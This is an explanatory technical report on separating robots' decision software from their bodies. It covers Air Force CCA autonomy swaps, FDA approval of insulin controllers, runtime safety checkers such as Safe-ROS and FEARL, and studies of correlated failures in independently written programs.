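The two aircraft are prototypes of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies beside crewed fighters and takes directions from their pilots. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. According to the U.S. Air Force's slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), these body makers also supply the flight autonomy, which performs the primary flight functions, and integrate the mission autonomy that another company supplies.

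Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) distinguishes flight autonomy, which handles basic operations such as taking off, following a path and landing, from mission autonomy, which works out how to carry out a human's broader directions. One Air Force commander called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". A-GRA standardises the connection between the two, so the flight software stays on the aircraft when the mission software changes.

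General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) is a first-hand account of the YFQ-42A's flight with outside software. In February, the crew switched on the autonomy from a ground console, and Collins Aerospace's program Sidekick then carried out a human operator's commands for more than four hours. The flight therefore tested whether outside software could follow instructions through the interface, but did not test its ability to fight.

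On 24 February, Anduril's YFQ-44A flew under two companies' software in a single flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the aircraft took off and flew itself to a chosen point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over for a series of test tasks. Anduril's Lattice then replaced Hivemind in the air and repeated the tasks before the aircraft landed. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programs, also described the switch publicly, so Anduril is not the only source for it.

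General Atomics had already switched between its own program and Hivemind on an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, in 2025. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the government's page on the interface, also describes a flight in which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ switched from Hivemind back to Northrop's own software. All three switches were between an outside program and one from the aircraft's maker. A switch between two outside programs would be better evidence that the maker gives its competitors equal access.

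Some accounts exaggerate how interchangeable the programs have proved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* states that Sidekick and Hivemind have each flown aircraft from both General Atomics and Anduril. The government's page repeats this as a claim about the two prototypes. But in the magazine article, Ben Bradley of Shield AI says that the Air Force paired his company with Anduril for flight tests, and that Hivemind flies the General Atomics CCA in simulation. Hivemind has flown General Atomics' older Avenger, which would make the magazine's statement true of Hivemind. None of these reports describes Sidekick flying an Anduril aircraft.

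Later flights were more demanding. In October, the pilot of a crewed F-22 fighter gave an Anduril CCA high-level directions in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Shield AI says Hivemind flew several of the CCAs together on 26 October (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). They also practised tactics against opponents beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

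The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* announces production contracts for both airframes and a pool of six mission-autonomy suppliers, which includes General Atomics and Anduril. The Air Force can license software from any of the six over six years, and it pays the full fee only if the software meets its needs. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI won funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases, and the Air Force plans to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027.

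These terms give the operator bargaining power, but they also give Anduril a conflict of interest, because it has to integrate outside software into its aircraft while competing to supply that software itself. Nothing suggests that it has treated a rival unfairly. Still, a slow integration would help Anduril's own product, and outsiders would find it hard to tell deliberate delay from ordinary engineering trouble. Few robot buyers could get similar terms. The Air Force can because it intends to field about 1,000 of these aircraft, but a warehouse that wants 20 humanoids has to accept whatever interface the body maker offers.

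### Where the safety boundary runs

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* claims that the separation allows updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". The Air Force's 2025 slides claim only that A-GRA "minimizes" effects on airworthiness.

The replaceable program probably has to do at least some of the work of preventing collisions, so each new version needs its own safety tests. The flight software can block a turn that would overstress the wings, but it may not detect that a gentle turn leads towards another aircraft. Shield AI advertises that Hivemind avoids obstacles and reroutes around no-fly zones. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is learning to use the aircraft, lists avoiding other aircraft among the basics that the new "AI pilots" must first show they can do.

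The flight software can also fail. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Nobody was injured, and the company changed the software before flights resumed in May. Its statement doesn't mention whether outside mission software was running, but a better mission program would probably not have saved the aircraft, because the fault was in the autopilot. An operator that can replace only the mission software still depends on the body maker to find and repair autopilot faults.

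### How civilian robots divide the work

Civilian interfaces differ mainly in how far down they let outside software reach.

| Interface or product | What outside software can decide | What usually stays with the body maker |
|---|---|---|
| VDA 5050 | Where each vehicle goes and when it may proceed | Steering, obstacle detection and braking |
| ROS 2 | Anything from a destination to a joint movement, if the maker exposes it | Motor drives, their built-in software and the safety controller |
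| Learned control model | Movements of the arms, the hands or the whole body | Conversion of movements into motor currents, and safety stops |

VDA 5050 is an open standard from two German industry associations, one for carmakers and one for machinery makers. It connects driverless transport vehicles to a central fleet controller. The controller sends each vehicle a route made of points and the paths between them, but releases only part of the route at a time, so it can hold a vehicle before a crossing until another has passed. The vehicle reports its position, battery level and errors, whether someone has pressed its emergency stop, and whether something has entered the zone its safety sensors monitor. The standard lets an operator mix vehicles from several makers or change the supplier of the fleet controller. The software that brakes for a person stays on the vehicle, and the vehicle's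 maker still controls it.

ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a collection of open-source libraries and tools for building robot software. Programs exchange messages in shared formats, such as a camera image with a timestamp or a speed for the whole robot, so one navigation program can drive wheeled bases from many makers. But ROS 2 doesn't require makers to accept commands at a particular level. One maker's robot may accept only a walking speed, while another's accepts a force for every joint. The driver that turns messages into motor signals often comes from the maker, and it can be closed-source even when all the software above it is open-source.

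A manufacturer can use shared code and keep full responsibility for its robot. Thomasmeyer, St. John and colleagues (2020), in *An Open, ROS2, AGVRA-Based Autonomy Software Architecture*, proposed that the US military give the makers of its ground robots a common base of software and require compatibility with it. The makers would build on that base and have less control over who wrote the software, but they would remain responsible and accountable for the result, including accidents.

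Connecting learned models to robots is less standardized. Google DeepMind's models have run on Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2, but fitting a model to a robot's body takes more than a shared set of messages. Physical Intelligence, an American company, trained its 2024 model π0 on data from seven robot configurations. The model produced 18 numbers for each step, enough for two arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso that rises and falls. For robots with fewer parts to control, the engineers filled the unused places with zeros. This solved the format problem, but the model still needed training examples from any body it had never controlled. When the company released the model in 2025, it reported that between 1 and 20 hours of data had been enough to adapt it to a variety of tasks. Each adaptation changes the model's parameters, so a test of the model on one robot is only weak evidence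 about the adapted version on another.

### A precedent from insulin pumps

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, already approves some decision software separately from the machine it controls. An automated insulin system has a sensor that measures glucose, an algorithm that calculates the dose and a pump that delivers it. In December 2019, the FDA created a device type for the algorithm alone, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller". The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that can accept commands from such a controller.

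The pump rule contains several requirements that a robot interface would also need. The pump must receive commands reliably, execute them and confirm them. Its maker must show that treatment stays safe if the connection to the controller fails. The pump must also record commands, malfunctions and lost connections. A similar rule for robots would give investigators the kind of logs they lacked when they tried to determine whether anyone had used the hidden tunnel in Unitree's Go1.

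The FDA has applied this division to real products. It reviewed the Tandem Mobi pump separately as a controller-compatible pump, according to the agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The FDA (2025) cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm as a controller in a letter of 3 December 2025. However, Insulet makes both that algorithm and the pump it runs on, so separate approval doesn't require separate companies. Tidepool Loop is a better example of decision software developed outside the pump's manufacturer. A nonprofit developed this dosing program and obtained clearance in 2023, and patients began using it in 2025 on a pump made by Sequel Med Tech.

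The precedent supports approving a decision module separately from its hardware, but only for use with hardware known to be suitable, since the FDA's definition covers control of "a compatible insulin pump". Dosing is also a much narrower task than moving a robot. An insulin controller typically adjusts one quantity every few minutes, and a wrong dose usually takes time to cause harm. A learned control model may command dozens of joints many times a second, and a wrong movement can injure someone immediately. Separate approval would therefore suit a program that chooses a robot's next task better than one that moves its limbs.

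### What a change of supplier proves

In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, Helfrich said that testing A-GRA with several partners proves the Air Force is "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". The flights support this claim for mission software. When a customer can switch suppliers, a supplier has less power to raise prices or neglect repairs, and the customer is less exposed if the supplier goes bankrupt.

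Replacing a supplier doesn't show that the replacement is safe. Hivemind and Lattice completed the same short list of test tasks, but they can still behave differently on other tasks. Jensen noted that the competing systems are neither the same nor completely equal. A pilot who has learned how one reacts may misjudge the other, even though both use the same messages.

An open interface doesn't show that the body is free of its maker's control. If Newag's trains had had an excellent open interface for outside driving software, the workshop SPS could have installed any program it liked. But if Dragon Sector's analysis is right, the trains would still not have started, because the locks were in their own controllers. Likewise, replacing a humanoid's decision software would not remove a hidden tunnel in its operating system. Only an examination of the body's own software and connections could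 reveal such locks or tunnels.

A second supplier can add another way to access the robot. The government's A-GRA page presents it as an advantage that the Air Force can send new behaviours to its entire uncrewed fleet at the same time. The Air Force can insist on controlling those updates itself, but a smaller operator may not be able to, and two companies would then have access to its robots instead of one.

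### The case for a single maker

Some robot makers think splitting the work between companies is a mistake. Figure, an American humanoid company, ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 to develop its models in-house. Its founder, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot company can't outsource its AI any more than it can outsource its hardware. Figure has a commercial interest in this view, but the engineering argument is serious. An interface passes on only the data its designers thought to include. A small change in a gripper's motor current may show that a box is starting to slip, and an outside model that never receives this reading may drop the box. A company that makes both the robot and the model can quickly add the reading and test the whole robot again.

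Using software from a separate supplier also takes more work than "plug and play" suggests. According to the government's page, software can move between platforms in hours, but Bradley says that integrating Hivemind with a new one takes weeks. ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that Anduril called the integration of separately developed software "a significant technical endeavor". A standard interface removes only part of this work. Ten bodies and ten programs would need 10 × 10 = 100 custom connections without a standard, but only 10 + 10 = 20 with one. Someone would still have to test whichever of the 100 combinations the operator wanted to use.

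Under A-GRA, the company that knows the airframe integrates the outside software, so its knowledge isn't lost. Having one company make both the aircraft and the software doesn't guarantee safety either. General Atomics knew the YFQ-42A better than anyone, and its autopilot still got the aircraft's weight wrong. Teams within one company can also leave their assumptions unwritten, whereas two companies have to write them down, and an inspector can then read them.

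The argument for having one company make both the robot's body and its decision software is strongest for balance and grip, where the software must react within milliseconds to forces that an interface may report too late. The argument is much weaker for choosing tasks and routes, where a delay of a tenth of a second rarely matters and a few well-defined commands are enough. An operator that wants a choice of suppliers should ask for it for the task and route software. The operator will still need a separate checker for the commands that reach the motors, and the right to inspect any lower-level software that the body maker still controls.

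## How can a separate checker keep a robot's actions safe?

A checker can limit what a robot's decision software does even if nobody understands how that software works. While the robot runs, the complex decision software proposes each action, and the much simpler checker compares the proposal with a safety condition before the motors receive it. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance, and researchers also call the checker a safety filter or a shield.

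The idea of a separate checker is older than today's learned models. In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) gave a simulated wheeled robot a "Safety Protection System" that could block unsafe commands from its controller. When they deliberately introduced faults into the controller, the system consistently caught them.

### From proposal to motor command

In the warehouse example, the learned model might propose carrying the tote towards the conveyor at 1.5 metres per second. The checker then goes through four steps, usually many times a second:

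1. It reads the robot's position and speed, and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. It computes the state the proposed action would leave the robot in at the next check.
3. It tests whether the robot could still reach a safe state from there.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it alters the command, for instance by lowering the speed, or replaces it with a fallback such as braking.

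In symbols, let x be the robot's current state, u the proposed action and f(x, u) the state that action leads to. Let b(x) be the fallback, and let S be the set of states from which the fallback still works. The checker sends the motors

- u, if f(x, u) is in S
- b(x), if it is not.

The robot may do whatever the model proposes as long as it can still be kept safe afterwards. A robot one centimetre from a wall at full speed hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision, so that state is outside S. Every action the checker passes keeps the robot in S, and so does the fallback, so a robot that starts in S never leaves it. A checker that alters commands looks for the action closest to u that keeps the robot in S.

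The argument holds for any model, whatever it proposes, so the checker can be small. But the argument depends on correct measurement of x, a correct prediction f and correct execution of b, and the maker of the robot's body may supply all three.

### A stopping distance, and how to falsify it

Take a robot heading for an obstacle that doesn't move. Let v be its speed, a its braking deceleration and t its reaction time, from the sensor's measurement to the moment the brakes act. The robot travels v·t before it starts braking and v²/(2a) while it brakes. With a free distance d, the safety condition is therefore

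v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

If t is 0.1 s and a is 3 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.525 m to stop. With only 0.4 m free, the checker has to hold it to a lower speed. Solving the condition for v gives

v ≤ −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad)

which comes to −0.3 + √2.49, or about 1.28 m/s. The checker has to apply this limit as the robot approaches. A robot that is already 0.4 m away and still moving at 1.5 m/s will hit the obstacle whatever the checker does.

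People need much more room because they keep walking while the robot brakes. The robot above takes 0.6 s to stop. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in that time, so the required gap grows to about 1.49 m. The formula in *How Snappy Is Your Robot?* (2020), a vendor's blog post, adds an allowance for how far a hand or arm can intrude before the sensors detect it.

According to the same post, engineers take the braking figure from product documentation or from tests. Suppose the checker reads it from the maker's firmware, which reports 6 m/s² when the true value is 3 m/s². The model proposes moving at 1.5 m/s with 0.4 m free. The checker computes a stopping distance of 0.15 + 0.1875 = 0.3375 m and passes the command because this is less than 0.4 m. The robot actually needs 0.525 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.87 m/s. Any reported figure above 4.5 m/s² would also lead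 to a crash, even if the checker's code had no bugs and its distance sensor were accurate.

Even an honest maker's braking figure may be wrong, because braking varies with a robot's pose, load and speed. A figure measured with an empty gripper may not hold for a full tote, for example. An operator can protect itself by measuring stopping distances with the heaviest load it will use, then entering a lower deceleration than it measured. Entering 2 m/s² instead of 3 reduces the speed limit at 0.4 m from 1.28 to 1.08 m/s. The checker can also compare every real stop with its prediction and lower the figure when the robot brakes worse than predicted, although one bad stop will already have happened by then.

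### A proof about one rule

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a checker built for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, navigates with standard ROS programs that estimate its position and plan its path, sometimes incorrectly. The checker enforces one rule: the robot must stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm.

Two small programs stop the robot when it gets too close to an obstacle. The first, which the researchers call an agent, reads the LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. When the shortest distance falls below 5 cm, the agent records the belief "too close", which triggers its only plan, sending a stop signal. The second program, the interceptor, sits between the navigation software and the motors. It passes on each velocity command unless it has received a stop signal, in which case it sends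 zero velocity instead.

The researchers verified the agent by model checking, in which a tool explores every possible run of a program. They showed that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped:

G(too_close → F stopped)

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". The rule requires an immediate stop, but the tool can't express that kind of timing, so a stop after an hour would satisfy the formula too. And "stopped" is an entry in the agent's memory, which the agent adds after sending the signal. It isn't a measurement of the wheels.

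The team modeled the interceptor's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that the model sends only zero-velocity commands after a stop request and otherwise passes commands through unchanged. The robot runs a Python version, so the proof covers the robot only if the two versions behave alike.

In a simulated nuclear store, the checker intervened so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to adjust the navigation software, and it still intervened several times afterwards. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and the robot stopped every time it detected one inside the threshold. They acknowledge that their proofs don't cover sensor errors, message delays or the motors. The checker also shared its LiDAR and computer with the navigation software, although a final version should separate them.

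The design has two further weaknesses. With the reaction time and braking of the worked example, a robot can stop within 5 cm only if it is moving slower than about 0.32 m/s. Above that speed, the proof is still valid, but the robot can't stop in time. The interceptor also lets the robot move unless it receives a stop signal, so if the agent crashes, the navigation software keeps driving. The usual remedy is to let the robot move only while the checker keeps sending an "all clear" signal.

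The researchers acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do what their checker does now. They chose software because they want to add more sophisticated fallbacks later, such as guiding the robot back to a door along stored waypoints.

### A small module that chooses the action

Developers can also build the checkable part into the decision software. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes one such design, called FEARL. A large controller reads images and plain-language instructions and condenses them into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module combines that list with readings from a safety sensor and chooses the action. The module is a neural network with two layers of 32 units, which is small enough for existing tools to analyse, while the large controller is far too big for them.

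Let s be the safety-sensor readings, z the controller's list and R a dangerous range of readings. The condition is

if s is in R, then for every possible z, the module's action is not one that the rules forbid in R.

On an indoor robot called Stretch 2, for example, the module must not choose "forward" when the LiDAR rays straight ahead read 0.2 m or less. Most importantly, this must hold for every possible z, so the module has to avoid the forbidden action even if the controller misunderstands the instruction or hallucinates an object.

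A verification tool searches the module's possible inputs for regions where the condition holds. Outside those certified regions, a runtime shield checks each action and replaces any that break the rules.

| Robot and controller | Certified share of inputs | Violations without and with the shield | Task success without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent in a 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
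| Simulated Stretch 2, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% and 0% | 73.1% and 71.3% |
| Simulated Stretch 2, SmolVLA (an existing robot model) | 91.2% | 2.7% and 0% | 80.1% and 68.2% |
| Simulated four-legged Unitree GO2 | 82.7% | 1.6% and 0% | 89.6% and 87.2% |
| Real Stretch 2, 18 runs | 77.1% | 27.8% and 0% | 61.1% and 61.1% |

On the real robot, collisions fell from 5 in 18 runs to none, while task success stayed the same. But 18 runs is a small sample, and even a robot that collided in 15% of its runs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 18 without a collision.

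The certificate is statistical. In the simulations, the tool aims for 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The 0.5% is a share of possible inputs, not of working time. A robot that spends its day beside walls could meet the unsafe inputs far more often than one in an open hall, and the bound that Corsi and colleagues derive is looser when that happens.

Safety also depends heavily on how software processes the sensor data before they reach the module. On the real robot, software reduced 1,080 LiDAR readings to 11 rays, about 18 degrees apart. Half a metre from the sensor, neighbouring rays are about 16 cm apart, so a chair leg could stand between them. When a ray returned no valid reading, the software entered the maximum range of 3 m, which the module treats as open space. It also averaged the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. A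 person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s would then be 16 to 32 cm closer than the average suggests. The rule begins to apply only at 20 cm. These problems don't contradict the proof, which concerns the numbers the module receives.

The 20 cm rule suits a robot whose top speed in simulation was 0.25 m/s. It would be too short for the warehouse robot, which needs 52.5 cm at 1.5 m/s. If obstacles are within 20 cm on both the left and the right, the rules also forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, which are the robot's only actions. Standing still would have to be added to the list. Every state in S must have a fallback, and it is easy to write rules that break this requirement without noticing.

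FEARL could make independent assessment easier because a model maker could keep its large model secret and give an inspector only the small module, the rules and the verification tool. The tool took less than an hour on each simulated task. The inspector would also need to confirm that the robot runs that module and that nothing else can command the motors.

### What the checker must not borrow from the maker

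Safe-ROS and FEARL show that part of a robot's software can be simple enough to verify. Neither shows that a checker can withstand faulty or hostile behavior by other software from the robot body's manufacturer. To do that, the checker needs its own sensors or validated inputs, its own computing hardware, a direct path to the motors, and rules that the manufacturer can't change alone.

A checker that gets people's positions from the maker's perception program will repeat that program's mistakes. It will also repeat errors in the maker's speed data, which usually comes from sensors in the robot's joints or wheels. If separate sensors are too expensive, the checker can compare the maker's data with another source. For example, an external camera can measure the robot's speed, and the checker can order a stop if that measurement disagrees with the maker's data. These comparisons also help against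 attacks such as LiDAR spoofing, which feeds the sensor false signals. Feng and colleagues note that spoofing can impair a LiDAR's detection of obstacles.

Running the checker on separate hardware keeps it at full speed when the main computer crashes or a learned model takes up the main computer's processor. It also makes it harder for the manufacturer's software to tamper with the checker's memory. Separately made programs may still fail together, since they may share a mistaken assumption.

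The path to the motors is the easiest of these to overlook. Safe-ROS's interceptor works only if every command passes through it. The version of ROS it uses doesn't by default restrict which programs can publish commands, so another program could publish straight to the motors' channel. Many industrial motor drives have an input called safe torque off, which prevents the motor from producing force regardless of the software's commands. A checker wired to that input can stop the motor without relying on the manufacturer's main program. FEARL's outdoor trial had no such connection, and the researchers assumed that a separate walking controller would reliably carry out each "forward" or "turn left".

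The checker's rules must be protected because a manufacturer that can change a limit from 0.5 m to 0.05 m over the network can disable the protection without touching the checker's code. Who is allowed to edit the rules after approval therefore matters as much as who wrote them.

Even a checker with all of this needs information from the maker, including braking figures and a list of the states that are safe for that robot's body. The operator can test much of this information.

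### Cameras that belong to the building

Cameras on walls and ceilings give a checker a view that the maker of the robot's body doesn't control. They can also see what a robot can't, such as a worker behind the cart it is lifting a tote from. Quartz (2026) gives the example of a self-driving forklift that slows down because a camera can see around a blind corner.

NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, a software design for such systems, turns video into commands in stages. According to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*, a perception program first tracks people and vehicles and reports when someone enters a zone, crosses a virtual line or gets too close to a machine. Another program combines reports from several cameras. A decision program, which can run on the isolated "safety island" of NVIDIA's computing module, then slows or stops the vehicle. A separate monitor checks the same video for camera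 faults.

The blueprint's decision logic is simple, but its perception is more complex. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* explains that the blueprint relies on a perception feed from outside its safety core. In the standard version, a learned detector produces that feed. The monitor compares the quality of each image with a baseline, so it probably won't detect the error if the detector misses a crouching worker in a sharp, ordinary-looking image.

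Using external cameras can also slow the robot's reaction. If video processing and the network raise the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.5 s, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 1.125 m to stop instead of 0.525 m. The stop signal also has to reach the robot, where the body maker's software may carry it out, so external cameras make the sensing independent but not the braking.

The blueprint is still an early version, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* warn against using some features in production. One preview feature monitors the perception program for faults. When it reports one, the sample decision programs only log incoming events and don't command a safe state. This is the same danger as in Safe-ROS, because a failure that stops the checker's output can be mistaken for an empty room. NVIDIA states that it hasn't validated this behaviour for safety use, and integrators can leave the feature out. The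 same release added a lockout that holds the decision program in a safe state after a fault until somebody releases it.

NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* adds that the trailer-loading example is validated for one forklift. If two enter the area, the system may not reliably match a command to the right forklift. Outsiders can read the source code, which helps them assess the system. NVIDIA calls the blueprint open source in its launch material, but according to the release notes, the code remains under a proprietary licence.

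### Harms that no distance captures

A robot can keep a safe distance from everyone and still put a glass cup on the edge of a table, which Corsi and colleagues give as an example of what FEARL can't check. It could also stack a heavy tote on a weak shelf or block a fire exit. To detect such harms, a program has to identify the objects and predict what may happen to them later.

Distance limits also fail for tasks that need contact. A robot that hands a tool to a worker can't stay half a metre away. Amit Goel, a product manager at NVIDIA, told Quartz that bringing a robot to a stop at an obstacle "is not enough for a humanoid robot". Engineers can instead limit force, pressure and energy. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, lists these limits for the human body. They cover a bump from the robot's arm much better than contact with a knife in its gripper.

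One reply is to restrict the robot's job until rules can cover its main dangers. Benjumea and colleagues argue that this is often feasible in nuclear work, where operations are tightly constrained, but may not be elsewhere. Woodman and colleagues derived their rules from the robot's tasks. They listed each task's hazards, graded them by severity and frequency, and required a safety measure for every hazard above a tolerable level. They graded the hazards by judgement, and warn that frequencies quickly get harder to estimate as a robot's surroundings become more complex.

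Feng and colleagues recommend using both a semantic check, which examines what an instruction means in its context, and a physical check, which tests whether the movement respects the limits of the robot and its surroundings. The semantic check can't replace the physical one, because an instruction with no harmful words can still produce a dangerous movement. A semantic check also usually needs another large learned model, which nobody can verify as thoroughly as a stopping rule. It is worth having as an extra barrier, but an operator shouldn't treat it as equal to the physical check.

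### The price of needless stops

If a checker tests a robot's commands ten times a second and wrongly orders a stop once in 100,000 tests, it will run 288,000 tests in an eight-hour shift and stop the robot needlessly about three times. A fleet of 20 robots would have about 58 needless stops per shift. Workers who have to restart a robot that often will look for a way to switch the checker off. Woodman and colleagues cite evidence that people neglect safety procedures in repetitive tasks, and note that some users accept a risk to save time.

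Rare interventions can also cause a task to fail. In FEARL's trial with SmolVLA, the shield replaced only 1.13% of the actions, yet task success fell by about 12 percentage points. An action that is safe in the moment may leave the robot badly placed for the next one. Corsi and colleagues therefore try to enlarge the certified region so that the shield intervenes less often.

Slowing the robot before stopping it is a less disruptive remedy. In the worked example, the robot loses about 15% of its speed at 0.4 m but keeps moving. Better sensors also help, because many needless stops begin with a mistaken detection. NVIDIA reports that forklifts inside trailers may crawl or halt because their onboard sensors mistake walls and cargo for obstacles. Muting those sensors, as NVIDIA's trailer-loading example does, restores the forklift's speed but leaves the external cameras as the main protection.

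### When stopping makes a robot fall

Cutting the power is the simplest fallback and the hardest for a maker's software to defeat. It suits a wheeled robot with brakes that engage when power is lost, but a humanoid such as Digit would fall over.

Digit's category 1 stop cuts the power only after a controlled halt. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the safety functions on Digit's dedicated controller meet performance level d, which permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Digit 5 can also steer around a person instead of stopping or sitting down. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) reports that Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the choice depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

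All these responses need working balance software, which the body maker writes. An outside checker can order the robot to sit, but the balance software has to carry out the order. If that software has failed, the checker can only cut the power. This is the most independent fallback, but it is also the most dangerous one for this kind of robot, because the robot then falls, perhaps with a 50-pound load in its hands.

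Sitting early reduces the problem, because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall if the checker later cuts its power. But if sitting takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. A robot of that height can reach another 1.7 m if it topples, so the checker has to act when the person is almost 5 m away. In a narrow aisle, the robot would spend much of its day sitting.

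Another option is a small backup balance program with its own computer, sensors and connection to the motors. It would only have to lower the robot safely, which is easier than walking and therefore easier to verify. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found a growing emphasis on control methods that cope with falls and hardware failures, while standards lag behind the technology. Agility has proposed a standard for balancing robots. Until such backups are common, the surest protection is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

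Even a robot that can't fall may stop in a dangerous place. Benjumea and colleagues point out that a robot halted beside a hazard in a nuclear store isn't necessarily safe. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, advises engineers to define approved ways of ending each action, then test them by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing its response with the approved ones. For the tote, those moments should include the middle of a step with a full load, because a humanoid that stops safely with empty hands may not be able to stop safely then.

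## Do separately made programs fail separately?

A checker protects people only if it works when the decision software fails. Suppose the checker and the decision software each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the program has to act correctly to prevent harm. Both will fail together only once in a million demands if their failures are independent. Having different people write the programs doesn't make their failures independent, because different people tend to make mistakes in the same places. The programs can therefore fail together even if, unlike the two checkers that shared a camera, they have no hardware in common.

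### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The promised reliability was calculated by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, which assumes that they fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). By then, the Airbus A310 already used two programs on different microprocessors to control its flaps, and Swedish State Railways turned signals near Gothenburg red whenever its two programs disagreed.

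Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar points and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, producing 241 yes-or-no results. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference in the 241 results counted as a failure.

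Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests, a tenth as many. Programs written in different states also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on all of them. If the two had been independent, they would probably never have failed on the same test.

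The shared faults were ordinary mistakes. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees when the chosen point is at an end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not to the specification.

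Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped devise N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment had measured a casual classroom process. They argued that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. A later UCLA study of six programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that UCLA had counted identical faults, not joint failures. A voter compares outputs, and two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults.

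The reply is one side's account, but it reports that a NASA team including one of the critics, John Kelly, also rejected independence after testing 20 programs written with a method close to UCLA's. The critics were right that Knight and Leveson's programs were written by students and were short, at about 1,000 lines at most. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used, and they didn't conclude that extra versions are useless. Their average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

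Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification. The 69 attempts used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, while about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the triangle is long and flat. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from most of the agent systems.

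Majority voting among three programs removes a mistake that only one of them makes, but not one that two of them share. Voting cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting a single bad program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419.

### Why hard situations cause joint failures

Software failures can be treated as random because it is uncertain which situation a program will meet next, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. A program that fails in one situation will fail again whenever exactly the same situation recurs. Each program has a set of situations it can't handle, and its failure probability is the total probability of meeting one of them.

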